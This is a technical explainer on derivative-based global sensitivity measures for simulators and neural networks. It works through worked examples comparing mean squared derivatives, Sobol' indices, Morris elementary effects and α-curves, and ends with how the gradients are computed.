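# Derivative-based global sensitivity measures for explaining black-box models

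## What does it mean to measure a model's dependence on its inputs with derivatives?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the output of a mathematical model depends on its inputs. A derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM) gives each input a score, which the analyst computes by taking the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input at many points and combining the results into one number. DGSMs come from engineering, where a simulation may have hundreds of inputs and need several minutes per run, and where a full breakdown of the output's variance can require too many runs to be practical. Researchers now apply them to machine-learning models too, because a trained neural network is also a function of many inputs and its derivatives are quick to compute.

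### Slopes at one point and slopes everywhere

A model can be written as a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ that takes $d$ numbers and returns one. It could be a simulator of atmospheric chemistry or a network that predicts house prices. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) call a model a black box if its workings are too complex for a human to follow, whether or not those workings can be inspected.

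Besides the function, the analyst needs an input distribution, which fixes the possible input values and how likely each of them is. For a simulator, the distribution usually expresses uncertainty about the inputs, such as a reaction rate known only to lie between two limits. For a trained model, it is usually the dataset. The same $f$ can get different scores under different distributions. The theory mostly assumes independent inputs, each uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) describes it as standard practice to start with such inputs and then transform them to their real distributions.

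The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the slope of the output in the direction of one input while the others stay where they are. The list of all $d$ partial derivatives is the gradient. Here is a model small enough to work out by hand, with two independent uniform inputs and the shorthand $u_i = x_i - 1/2$:

$$f = u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$$

Its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 + 6u_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 2 + 6u_1.$$

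At the centre of the square, where both $u$'s are zero, the gradient is (1, 2), and $x_2$ looks twice as influential as $x_1$. At the corner $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, the gradient is (4, −1), so $x_1$ has the steeper slope and increasing $x_2$ lowers the output. The slope in $x_1$ is zero everywhere on the line $x_2 = 1/3$. These slopes are all correct where they were calculated, but each is a poor guide to the function's slopes at other points.

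Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, distinguishes local from global sensitivity by what the analyst is studying. A local derivative describes one particular solution of the model, while a global measure describes the model itself over the whole box of possible inputs. For a linear model the difference vanishes, since the slopes are the same everywhere. For any other model, the gradient an analyst reports depends partly on which "nominal" or baseline point they chose.

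The remedy is to average. The most studied measure is the mean squared derivative,

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the input distribution. The square keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling (averaging the absolute slope is the main alternative). For the definition to make sense, $f$ needs derivatives, and their mean square has to be finite.

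In the example, $u_2$ averages to zero and $u_2^2$ averages to 1/12, the variance of a uniform variable on an interval of length one. So

$$\nu_1 = \mathbb{E}[(1+6u_2)^2] = 1 + \tfrac{36}{12} = 4, \qquad \nu_2 = \mathbb{E}[(2+6u_1)^2] = 4 + \tfrac{36}{12} = 7.$$

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, classes DGSM as global because the derivatives come from the entire input space. This is reasonable, but $\nu$ is still an average of local values. Its calculation never compares the output at two widely separated inputs, and this causes much of what can go wrong with the measure.

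The square root of $\nu_i$ is a typical slope, so $\nu_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in $x_i$ from a typical point. If $\nu_1 = 4$, the typical slope is 2, and changing $x_1$ by 0.01 moves the output by about 0.02. The value of $\nu_i$ also depends on the units of $x_i$. If $x_1$ is a length, switching from metres to centimetres divides $\nu_1$ by 10,000 without changing the model.

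### Shares of the output's spread

A different question is how much of the output's variation each input causes. As the inputs range over their distribution the output spreads out, with some variance $D$, and one would like to divide $D$ among the inputs. For independent inputs there is a clean way to do it, which Sobol′ built on a splitting of $f$ into pieces:

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \cdots + f_{12\dots d}(x_1,\dots,x_d)$$

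Here $f_0$ is the mean output. The main effect $f_i(x_i)$ is the average of $f$ over every input except $x_i$, minus $f_0$. The two-input term $f_{ij}$ is the joint effect of $x_i$ and $x_j$ beyond the sum of their main effects, and higher-order terms follow the same pattern, up to the term that involves all the inputs. The terms with two or more inputs make up the interaction. Every term except $f_0$ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. This condition makes the decomposition unique and the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $D$. If the inputs are correlated, covariances between the terms appear, so the variances alone no longer add up to $D$, and the decomposition may no longer be unique.

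Let $D_i$ be the variance of $f_i$. The first-order Sobol' index is the share that $x_i$ contributes on its own,

$$S_i = \frac{D_i}{D},$$

and the total Sobol' index $S_i^{\text{tot}}$ is the share of all the pieces in which $x_i$ takes part, alone or in company. There is a more practical reading, which Campolongo and colleagues give for the first-order index: it is the fraction of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of $x_i$. The total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if someone learned everything except $x_i$.

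An input's first-order index can be much smaller than its total index, which also includes interactions. Sobol′ imagines a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Both first-order indices may be tiny while the interaction between the inputs is large, because the compounds that matter contain both elements. Anyone who looked only at first-order indices would then dismiss the two inputs that drive the output.

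In the worked example no calculation of the pieces is necessary, since $u_1$, $2u_2$ and $6u_1u_2$ already average to zero in the required way. Their variances are

$$\tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \tfrac{4}{12}, \qquad 36\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{3}{12},$$

which sum to $D = 8/12 = 2/3$. Dividing by $D$ gives $S_1 = 0.125$, $S_2 = 0.5$ and an interaction share of 0.375. Each total index adds that interaction to the input's own share:

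| Input | Slope at the centre | $\nu_i$ | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The total indices sum to 1.375, more than one, because the interaction counts towards both inputs.

### Redrawing one input

There is a way to get the total index without splitting $f$ at all. Draw a point $x$ from the input distribution and run the model. Then draw a fresh value for $x_i$ alone, leave the other inputs as they were, and run the model again at this new point $x'$. The variance due to $x_i$ in total is half the mean squared change:

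$$D_i^{\text{tot}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x) - f(x')\right)^2\right]$$

The formula holds because the mean squared difference between two independent draws of any random quantity is twice its variance. If the other inputs are fixed, half the mean squared change is therefore the variance that $x_i$ produces at those values, and averaging over all values of the other inputs gives its total contribution to the variance. Sobol′ proves the formula for whole groups of inputs and credits earlier versions to Jansen and colleagues (1994) and to Šaltenis and Dzemyda (1982).

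Redrawing $x_1$ in the example changes the output by $(1+6u_2)(u_1 - u_1')$. The first factor has mean square 4, and the squared gap between two independent uniform draws averages 1/6. Half the product of these two averages is 1/3, and dividing by $D = 2/3$ gives an index of 0.5, as before. For $x_2$, the same steps give $\tfrac12 \cdot 7 \cdot \tfrac16 = 7/12$, and dividing by $D$ gives an index of 0.875.

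The formula also gives the error caused by fixing an input. *The history of Derivative based Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Kucherenko, 2026), a set of lecture slides, states that fixing $x_i$ at a randomly drawn value causes an average mean squared error of $2S_i^{\text{tot}}$, measured as a fraction of the output variance. For $x_1$ this is 1, the same error as always predicting the model's mean, even though $x_1$ by itself accounts for only an eighth of the variance. Fixing $x_1$ at its midpoint halves the error to 0.5, and Sobol′ showed that no choice of value can make the error smaller than the total index.

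The numbers 4 and 7 in the redraw calculation are the $\nu$ values, and the total indices are in the same ratio because $f$ in this example is linear in each input when the other is fixed. The slope over a tiny change therefore equals the slope over the whole range, and the total variance due to $x_i$ is exactly $\nu_i/12$. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, offer $\nu_i/(12D)$ as a rough estimate of the total index in general, but they have no reliable error estimate for it and expect it to hold only where the curvature in $x_i$ is negligible.

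The two questions can have different answers. Suppose the model has a third input that adds $0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$, a ripple with twenty full waves between 0 and 1. Its slope reaches $4\pi$, about 12.6, and its mean squared derivative is $8\pi^2$, about 79. By $\nu$, $x_3$ is more than ten times as important as $x_2$. Yet the ripple's variance is only 0.005, less than one per cent of the output's variance. Which measure is more useful depends on what the analyst wants to know. If $x_3$ comes from an imprecise sensor, the ripple is a problem, because an error of 0.0125 in the reading can shift the output by 0.1, about three times the typical effect of the same error in $x_2$. If the aim is to explain why outputs differ across the population of inputs, $x_3$ is close to irrelevant.

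Sobol' and Kucherenko proved that, for independent uniform or normal inputs, a small $\nu_i$ implies a small total index. The ripple shows that an input with a large $\nu_i$ can also have a small total index. Practitioners therefore mainly use $\nu_i$ for screening, which means finding inputs they can safely ignore, and are much warier of using it for ranking, which means putting the important inputs in order. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) rules ranking out altogether. That seems too strong for models close to linear, where $\nu_i$ and the total index tend to order the inputs the same way.

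### From elementary effects to DGSM

The idea of averaging slopes over the input range is older than the name. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, considered computer models that were deterministic, had many inputs and were too complicated for ordinary mathematical analysis, and asked which inputs had important effects. His building block was the elementary effect, the change in output when one input moves by a fixed and fairly large step $\Delta$, divided by that step:

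$$EE_i(x) = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_d) - f(x)}{\Delta}$$

The inputs take values on a grid with $p$ levels. A common choice is an even $p$ with $\Delta = p/(2(p-1))$, which gives a step of 2/3 for four levels. The analyst runs the model at a random grid point, moves one input by $\Delta$ and runs it again, then moves another input from the new position, and continues until every input has moved once. This path takes $d+1$ runs and gives one elementary effect per input, whereas computing each effect from a separate pair of runs would take $2d$. The analyst generates $r$ such paths, typically between 10 and 50, each from a new starting point, and summarises each input's effects by their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A large $\mu$ indicates an influential input, while a large $\sigma$ indicates that the effect varies across the input space because of curvature or interaction,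 which the method does not distinguish between.

On a four-level grid in the worked example, the elementary effect of $x_1$ is −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on the level of $x_2$. If the levels are equally likely, the mean effect is 1 and the standard deviation is larger, about 2.2. Because $f$ is linear in $x_1$, all of this variation comes from the interaction with $x_2$.

Morris listed as an advantage that the method does not assume that only a few inputs matter, that the output is monotonic in each input, or that a low-order polynomial approximates the model well. However, positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, leaving an important input with $\mu$ near zero. Users had to read $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together to catch such cases, which is awkward for models with many inputs and outputs. Campolongo and colleagues proposed averaging the absolute values of the effects instead, and called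 this measure $\mu^*$. For $x_1$ above, it is 2 instead of 1. They also improved the walks by generating 500 to 1,000 candidate paths and keeping a small set, such as ten, that lie furthest apart. On test functions, $\mu^*$ ranked inputs similarly to the total Sobol' index, but nobody had proved why.

Work on true derivatives had meanwhile begun. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) traces it to a 1995 conference paper in which Sobol' and Gershman defined a sensitivity estimator as a normalised integral of partial derivatives. *Monte Carlo evaluation of derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2009) took up the approach and coined the acronym DGSM. Accounts differ slightly on who first wrote down $\nu$. *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko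 and Song, 2016) credits the 2009 paper, while Kucherenko's later slides equate the 1995 quantity with $\nu$. Sobol' and Kucherenko published the proof linking $\nu$ to the total index in 2009 as well.

DGSM replaces Morris's large step with a derivative, and his fixed grid with random or evenly scattered points. Kucherenko and Iooss present this as a gain in accuracy, because a step comparable to the whole input range misses any feature much narrower than itself. Morris's method misses the ripple in $x_3$, for example. On the four-level grid, every elementary effect of $x_3$ is about 0.13, although the true slope reaches 12.6. But this may not always be a flaw, since the large step ranks $x_3$ well below the other two inputs, as a variance-based ranking also does.

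The older method is still used, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes it as a frequent first step before a more computationally demanding analysis. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) classes elementary effects as "derivative-based" and combines their mean and variance into a DGSM score. Readers who see a DGSM in an applied paper should therefore check whether it is based on derivatives or on slopes calculated over large steps.

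Neural-network researchers arrived at input derivatives separately. Training a network requires computing gradients efficiently, and the same methods give the gradient with respect to the inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues cite the example of saliency maps, which Simonyan and co-authors described in 2014 and which show how sensitive a network's prediction is to the colour value of each pixel. A saliency map is a local measure in the sense used above, since it is computed for one image. Averaging the squared input gradients over a dataset gives $\nu$, with the dataset as the input distribution. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine learning developed largely independently of sensitivity analysis and reinvented parts of it, including the decomposition of a function into main effects and interactions, which has its roots in work by Hoeffding in 1948.

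### The fitted model and the world behind it

All of these scores, derivative-based or variance-based, are properties of $f$ and the input distribution, not of the process that produced the data. For example, a network that forecasts rain from a barometer reading may have a steep slope in that reading, which gives the reading a high score. But turning the barometer's needle by hand would change the forecast without changing the weather. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that a predictive model alone cannot establish whether an input causes the real outcome. That requires further assumptions, such as a causal graph, and we cannot tell the direction of causation even from a model that predicts perfectly. Two networks that fit the same data equally well can also have different slopes, and therefore different scores for the same input.

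Simulators are in a somewhat better position, because their equations are meant to describe mechanisms. But an input whose effect the programmers left out gets a score of zero, however much it matters in nature. When Campolongo and colleagues applied their revised method to a model of dimethylsulphide, a gas that plays a part in climate change, they appropriately treated the scores as information about the model. They concluded that some of its components might need more thorough work and that others could be simpler.

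## How should the derivatives at many points be combined into one score?

Once an analyst has the slopes at many points, each input has a long list of numbers attached to it. There are several reasonable ways to reduce the list to one score, and they can disagree about which input matters most. Take the model

$$f = (x_1 - \tfrac12)^2 + 0.1\,x_2$$

with independent inputs, both uniform between 0 and 1. Plotted against $x_1$, the output is a valley with its floor at 1/2, and the slope $2(x_1 - \tfrac12)$ runs from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right end. The slope in $x_2$ is 0.1 everywhere. The inputs do not interact, so the output variance splits cleanly between them.

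| Summary | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean of the slopes | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute derivative, $\mu^*$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared derivative, $\nu$ | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| Root of $\nu$ | 0.577 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the slopes | 0.577 | 0 |
| Largest absolute slope | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the output variance | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The signed mean ranks the inputs in reverse order. The standard deviation ranks them correctly but gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although $x_2$ accounts for 13 per cent of the variance.

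### The signed mean

Economists and statisticians know the signed mean as the average partial effect. *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* (Klyne and Shah, 2023) describes it as a generalisation of a regression coefficient. If the expected outcome has the form $\theta x + g(z)$, where $z$ is all the other inputs and $g$ is any function, then the average slope in $x$ is exactly $\theta$. Interest in it dates from the 1980s, when Stoker and others studied models in which the outcome is an unknown function of a weighted sum of the inputs. In these models, the average slope for an input is proportional to its weight.

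The signed mean measures how much the average output would change, per unit of increase, if everyone's $x$ went up by the same tiny amount. Klyne and Shah note that, under suitable assumptions about confounding, it can also be interpreted causally as the average effect of a very small change in a treatment. Cancellation is correct here because if half the population gains from the change and the other half loses as much, the average effect is zero.

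However, the signed mean can be a very poor measure of how much a model depends on an input. For a uniform input on the interval from 0 to 1, integrating the slope gives the difference between the output at the two ends, so the signed mean equals the average of $f(1,z) - f(0,z)$, whatever happens in between. The two ends of the valley are equally high, so the result is zero. In the lecture slides *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Prieur (2021) objects that the averaged derivative "does not discriminate enough". A signed mean well away from zero shows that the model responds to the input, but a value near zero shows very little about whether it does.

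Electricity demand in Madrid is a real example of the same problem. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) trained a network to predict the city's daily demand from the temperature and the type of day. Heating raises demand in cold weather and air conditioning raises it in hot weather, so the slope of the network's predictions with respect to temperature is negative in winter and positive in summer. These positive and negative slopes largely cancel when averaged over the year, which could make temperature look far less important than it is.

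One benefit of cancellation is that it reduces the effect of errors in the fitted model's derivatives. Klyne and Shah warn that a regression method trained to predict well can still produce arbitrarily bad derivatives. A fitted curve that wiggles slightly around the true one has small prediction errors but badly wrong slopes. In the signed mean, the upward and downward parts of a wiggle mostly offset each other, whereas in $\mu^*$ and $\nu$ they add up. Instead of relying on this cancellation, Klyne and Shah smooth the fitted function before differentiating it and then correct the remaining bias.

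### Absolute values or squares

For uniform inputs, the mean absolute derivative $\mu^*$ is also the total distance the output moves, up and down, as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 with the other inputs fixed, averaged over those other inputs. In the valley, the output falls by 1/4 and rises by 1/4, so $\mu^*$ is 1/2. The score doesn't show the direction of the effect or whether the output changes steadily or in one short burst.

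The mean squared derivative $\nu$ depends on how abruptly the output moves. Suppose input $a$ has slope 1 everywhere, while input $b$ has slope 5 on the middle tenth of its range and slope 0 elsewhere. Then $a$ has $\mu^* = 1$ and $\nu = 1$, and $b$ has $\mu^* = 0.5$ and $\nu = 2.5$, so $\mu^*$ ranks $a$ higher and $\nu$ ranks $b$ higher. In this example, $\mu^*$ gives the same ranking as the variance, to which $a$ contributes about 0.083 and $b$ about 0.058.

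Kucherenko and Iooss nevertheless call the two criteria equivalent from a practical point of view. The same algorithm computes both, and two inequalities connect them:

$$\mu_i^* \le \sqrt{\nu_i}, \qquad \nu_i \le C\,\mu_i^*,$$

where $C$ is the largest absolute slope. But the inequalities leave plenty of room for disagreement when $C$ is well above the typical slope, and inputs $a$ and $b$ satisfy both of them. "Equivalent" seems fair for smooth models whose slopes do not vary much, and too generous otherwise.

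The main reason to prefer $\nu$ is theoretical. Variance is an average of squares, and the proof that a small $\nu_i$ implies a small total Sobol' index uses squared slopes. The second inequality gives the same assurance for a small $\mu^*_i$ only when $C\mu^*_i$ is also small, and the analyst may not know $C$. Prieur therefore recommends the mean square more for screening than for ranking.

Taking the square root of $\nu$ gives the score the units of a slope without changing the ranking of the inputs. However, it shrinks the ratios between scores, so a bar chart could give readers quite a different impression of the same results. In the valley model, $\nu$ is 33 times larger for $x_1$ than for $x_2$, while its square root is about six times larger.

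Both versions appear in work on neural networks. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) takes $\nu$ as the natural measure of an input's global importance and estimates it by averaging the squared slopes over the observations. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) averages absolute values or squares too, expressly to avoid cancellation, but differentiates the network's loss (its prediction error on a training example) instead of its output. One advantage is that the loss is a single number however many outputs the network has. The score then measures something else, however. If the loss is the squared error $(y - f)^2$, its derivative is

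$$-2\,(y - f)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

so each slope carries a weight proportional to the size of the error at that point. Where the network fits an example perfectly, the derivative is zero for every input, however steep the function is there.

### Units and scaling

Like $\nu$, the other summaries depend on the units of the inputs, so a change of units can reverse a ranking. In the valley model, switching $x_1$ from metres to centimetres would reduce $\nu_1$ from 0.333 to 0.000033, far below $\nu_2 = 0.01$.

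The usual remedy is to multiply $\nu_i$ by the variance of the input, $\sigma_i^2$. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the variance by 10,000 and divides $\nu_i$ by the same factor, so the product $\sigma_i^2\nu_i$ stays the same. Dividing each input by its standard deviation before computing the slopes has the same effect. For $\mu^*$ and the square root of $\nu_i$, the factor is $\sigma_i$ instead of $\sigma_i^2$.

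Scaling by the standard deviation removes the arbitrary choice of units, but it assumes that one standard deviation is a comparable change for every input. That suits an analyst who wants to explain why outputs differ across a population. An engineer deciding which of two sensors to calibrate should instead scale by the sensors' errors, which may have little to do with how widely the readings vary. A few extreme values can also inflate the standard deviation and therefore the score. Mapping each input onto the interval from 0 to 1 scales by the full range, which is usually affected even more by outliers.

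The scaled score also extrapolates each local slope over about one standard deviation of the input. For an input uniform between 0 and 1, the score is $\nu_i/12$, which equals the total variance due to $x_i$ if $f$ is linear in that input. In the valley model, it gives the correct value for $x_2$, 0.00083. For $x_1$ it gives 0.028, five times the true value of 0.0056, because the output falls to the valley floor and then rises again, which cancels part of the change.

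### Reading the mean and standard deviation together

A pair of numbers can avoid some of the losses of a single score. NeuralSens, the package for the statistical language R that Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz built, works on multilayer perceptrons. These are networks in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed activation function. The package obtains the slopes by multiplying derivatives layer by layer, evaluates them at every row of a dataset and reports three summaries for each input: the signed mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square. It labels the last of these "mean squared sensitivity", although the formula includes the root. The three always satisfy

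$$\nu_i = (\text{signed mean})^2 + (\text{standard deviation})^2,$$

so any two of them determine the size of the third.

Pizarroso and colleagues give three rules for reading the results:

- If the mean and the standard deviation are both near zero, the output does not depend on the input.
- If the mean differs from zero and the standard deviation is near zero, the relationship is linear.
- If the standard deviation differs from zero, the relationship is non-linear, whatever the mean.

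One test of the rules used simulated data with three standard normal inputs. The output was $X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus a little noise, so $X_3$ had no effect. In the trained network, the slope for $X_1$ had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2, which marks $X_1$ as non-linear. The slope for $X_2$ stayed close to its true value of −0.5. The slope for $X_3$ had a mean of −0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.030.

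The rules give the right answers here, but someone still has to decide that 0.030 counts as zero. According to the NeuralSens paper, setting such a limit for the standard deviation is not easy, and an input with a weak but real effect could produce a similar figure. The third rule is also too narrow, because a high standard deviation can come from interaction between inputs instead of curvature, as in the Morris method.

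For a network with several outputs, NeuralSens computes an overall signed mean by averaging over the outputs. If the outputs are class probabilities, they sum to one, so their derivatives with respect to any input sum to zero at every point. The overall signed mean is then zero for every input, even one that decides the classification. The root mean square, which NeuralSens also averages over the outputs, does not cancel in this way.

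The paper also states that networks that predict precisely enough will have the same derivatives, regardless of their structure and training. Klyne and Shah's warning that good predictors can have bad derivatives contradicts this, and their argument is stronger. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a model changes no prediction by more than 0.001 but shifts its slope by as much as 1.

### The α-curve

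The mean absolute derivative, the root of $\nu$ and the largest slope all belong to one family. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, use the generalised mean of order $\alpha$,

$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(n)})\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th of $N$ data points. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives $\mu^*$, and $\alpha = 2$ gives the root of $\nu$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, $M_\alpha$ approaches the largest absolute slope in the dataset. Plotting $M_\alpha$ against $\alpha$ gives one curve for each input, the α-curve.

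These scores can be derived by imagining a small shift of the input at every data point, with the shifts chosen to change the outputs as much as possible. The resulting score depends on how the sizes of the shifts and of the output changes are totalled. If each point can move independently up to some limit, adding up the absolute output changes leads to $\mu^*$, and taking the root of the sum of their squares leads to the root of $\nu$. If the total size of the shifts is limited instead, and the output changes are totalled in the same way as the shifts, the outputs change most when only the steepest point is shifted, which leads to the maximum absolute derivative. The theorem shows that each of these scores is a legitimate measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't establish which one an analyst should use.

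An α-curve never falls as $\alpha$ increases, because a higher power gives more weight to the steeper slopes and moves the mean towards the largest of them. Input $b$ from above, with slope 5 on a tenth of its range, has $M_\alpha = 5 \times 0.1^{1/\alpha}$. This is 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$, about 1.6 at $\alpha = 2$ and 2.8 at $\alpha = 4$, and it approaches 5 as $\alpha$ grows. The curve for input $a$ stays at 1, and the two curves cross near $\alpha = 1.4$.

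A flat curve means that the slope has the same size at every data point. Pizarroso and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a linear effect, and a curve that is flat at zero as a sign of an irrelevant input. A curve that rises early indicates that the slope varies over much of the dataset, while one that starts low and rises late indicates that the output is unusually steep in a small region. In their network for California house prices, for example, latitude had a lower average slope than longitude but a higher maximum. They advise removing an input only if its whole curve is low, including the maximum.

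Because the family uses absolute values, a flat curve does not quite prove linearity. A V-shaped function has slope −1 on one side and 1 on the other, so its curve is flat at height 1. The theorem excludes this function by requiring two continuous derivatives, but a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged, can represent it exactly. Comparing the signed mean with $\mu^*$ distinguishes this function from a linear one, because the two means have the same size only if the slope never changes sign. The curves also cannot distinguish an input's own non-linearity from its interactions with other inputs, as Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge.

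Once the slopes are available, the curves need no further model runs. In the journal version, *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025) found that plotting up to $\alpha = 16$ and then adding the maximum was enough. NeuralSens now also draws the curves, by default up to $\alpha = 15$, according to R Documentation's *Sensitivity alpha-curve associated to MLP function*.

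### A cube root and an infinite score

To test the curves, Pizarroso and colleagues drew 50,000 samples of standard normal inputs and computed the output as

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}.$$

The remaining inputs had no effect. The derivatives were taken from the formula, so that errors in a trained network could not affect the result. $X_3$ looked almost irrelevant by the usual summaries, far below $X_1$ and $X_2$. Its α-curve also started near zero, but it rose rapidly beyond $\alpha = 4$ and ended far above the flat line of $X_2$. The paper concluded that $X_3$ is locally important near zero, where small changes in it cause large changes in $Y$.

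The first half of this conclusion is right. The slope in $X_3$ is $\tfrac{1}{30}|X_3|^{-2/3}$, which grows without limit as $X_3$ approaches zero. However, the changes in $Y$ are small. Moving $X_3$ from −0.01 to 0.01 shifts the output by about 0.043, and moving $X_2$ by the same amount shifts it by 0.04. A change in $X_3$ centred on zero can shift the output more than an equal change in $X_2$ only within about 0.011 of zero, where fewer than one sample in a hundred falls. $X_3$ contributes roughly 0.1 per cent of the output variance, so an analyst who dropped it would lose almost nothing, unless the study were specifically about very small disturbances around zero.

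There is a deeper problem with the example, because the true mean squared derivative of $X_3$ is infinite. Squaring the slope gives a multiple of $|X_3|^{-4/3}$. The normal density is nearly constant close to zero, so what matters is the integral

$$\int_{\varepsilon}^{1} x^{-4/3}\,dx = 3\left(\varepsilon^{-1/3} - 1\right),$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The mean absolute derivative does exist and is about 0.083. In general $M_\alpha$ has a finite true value for $X_3$ only when $\alpha$ is below 3/2. Everything further along the curve, including the root of $\nu$ and the late rise, depends on how many samples the analyst happened to draw.

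The computed estimate of $\nu$ is still finite, because no sampled point lies exactly at zero. With $N$ samples, the closest point typically lies at a distance of around $1/N$, so the estimate grows roughly in proportion to $N^{1/3}$. At 50,000 samples, the square root of the estimate for $X_3$ is typically a few tenths, against 2 for both $X_1$ and $X_2$. By a rough calculation, $X_3$ would rank as the most important input with a few billion samples, even though the model had not changed.

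$\nu$ can be estimated only if it exists, and for the cube root it does not. Recomputing the score with more samples is a sensible check, but it can miss this problem. For $\sqrt{x}$ with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, the squared slope is $1/(4x)$, and its integral also diverges, though only logarithmically. Going from a thousand samples to a million roughly doubles the typical estimate, so after a modest increase in sample size the estimate could easily appear to have converged. It is safer to check the simulator's equations for roots and logarithms whose arguments can reach zero.

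A network trained on data from such a function will normally have a finite $\nu$, because the usual activation functions keep its slopes bounded. But the network can only approximate the infinitely steep part with a finite slope, and the input's score depends on how steep that slope is. A larger network, or one trained for longer, may follow the curve closer to zero and give the same input a higher score, even though its predictions hardly change.

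## How are the scores computed, and how many model runs do they need?

The mean squared derivative $\nu_i$ is an average over the whole input distribution, and an analyst has to estimate it from a finite number $N$ of points. The procedure is short:

1. Draw $N$ points from the input distribution, or take $N$ rows of the dataset.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ at each point.
3. Square every partial derivative.
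4. For each input, average its $N$ squares. This average is the estimate of $\nu_i$.
5. Divide the standard deviation of those squares by $\sqrt{N}$ to get a standard error.

In the model $f = u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$, the squared slopes in $x_1$ have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 4.4. With 100 random points, the standard error is 0.44, or 11 per cent of the score. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 12,000 points. An error of 11 per cent is usually small enough for screening, because the scores of important and unimportant inputs often differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

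The standard error can be badly wrong when an input matters only in a small region. For example, the earlier input $b$ has a slope of 5 on a tenth of its range and 0 elsewhere. Twenty random points all miss the steep part about 12 per cent of the time, and then both the estimate and its standard error are zero.

With random points, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Quasi-random points, such as those of a Sobol' sequence, fill the input space more evenly, and for smooth functions the error can shrink almost as fast as $1/N$. In the example, the slope in $x_1$ depends only on $x_2$, so 100 evenly spaced values of $x_2$ give $\nu_1$ to within 0.0003. This case is easy because the points have to cover only one input. The advantage is smaller when the slopes depend on many inputs at once or change abruptly.

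Kucherenko and Song used Sobol' sequences in all their numerical tests. The standard error in step 5 does not apply to these points, because they are not independent. Kucherenko and Song instead measured the error by comparing the results of 25 independent runs with the exact answer. An analyst who does not know the exact answer can randomise the sequence several times and use the scatter of the results to estimate the error. For a model trained on data, the dataset often supplies the points, so the analyst does not choose them.

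### Three ways to get a gradient

If the model is a simple formula, the analyst can differentiate it by hand. Otherwise the simplest method is finite differences, which uses the formula for Morris's elementary effect with a very small step $\delta$ instead of a large one.

Each point needs one run at $x$ and one more for each of the $d$ inputs, so $N$ points need $N(d+1)$ runs. The method works on any simulator, even one whose code the analyst cannot see, but numerical noise in the output can make the result inaccurate if $\delta$ is too small.

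Automatic differentiation needs access to the code. It treats the program as a long chain of elementary operations, each with a known derivative, and combines them by the chain rule. The results are exact up to rounding. In forward mode, the computer carries derivatives along from the inputs to the output, and the cost still grows with the number of inputs. Reverse mode starts at the output and works backwards. The example model shows how. The computer first evaluates

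$$a = 1 + 6u_2, \qquad b = u_1 a, \qquad f = b + 2u_2,$$

and stores the intermediate values. Going backwards, $f$ changes one for one with $b$. Since $b = u_1a$, the derivative with respect to $u_1$ is $a$, and the derivative with respect to $a$ is $u_1$. The input $u_2$ affects $f$ directly with slope 2 and through $a$ with slope $6u_1$, so its derivative is $2 + 6u_1$. A single backward pass has produced both slopes, and it would do the same for a thousand inputs.

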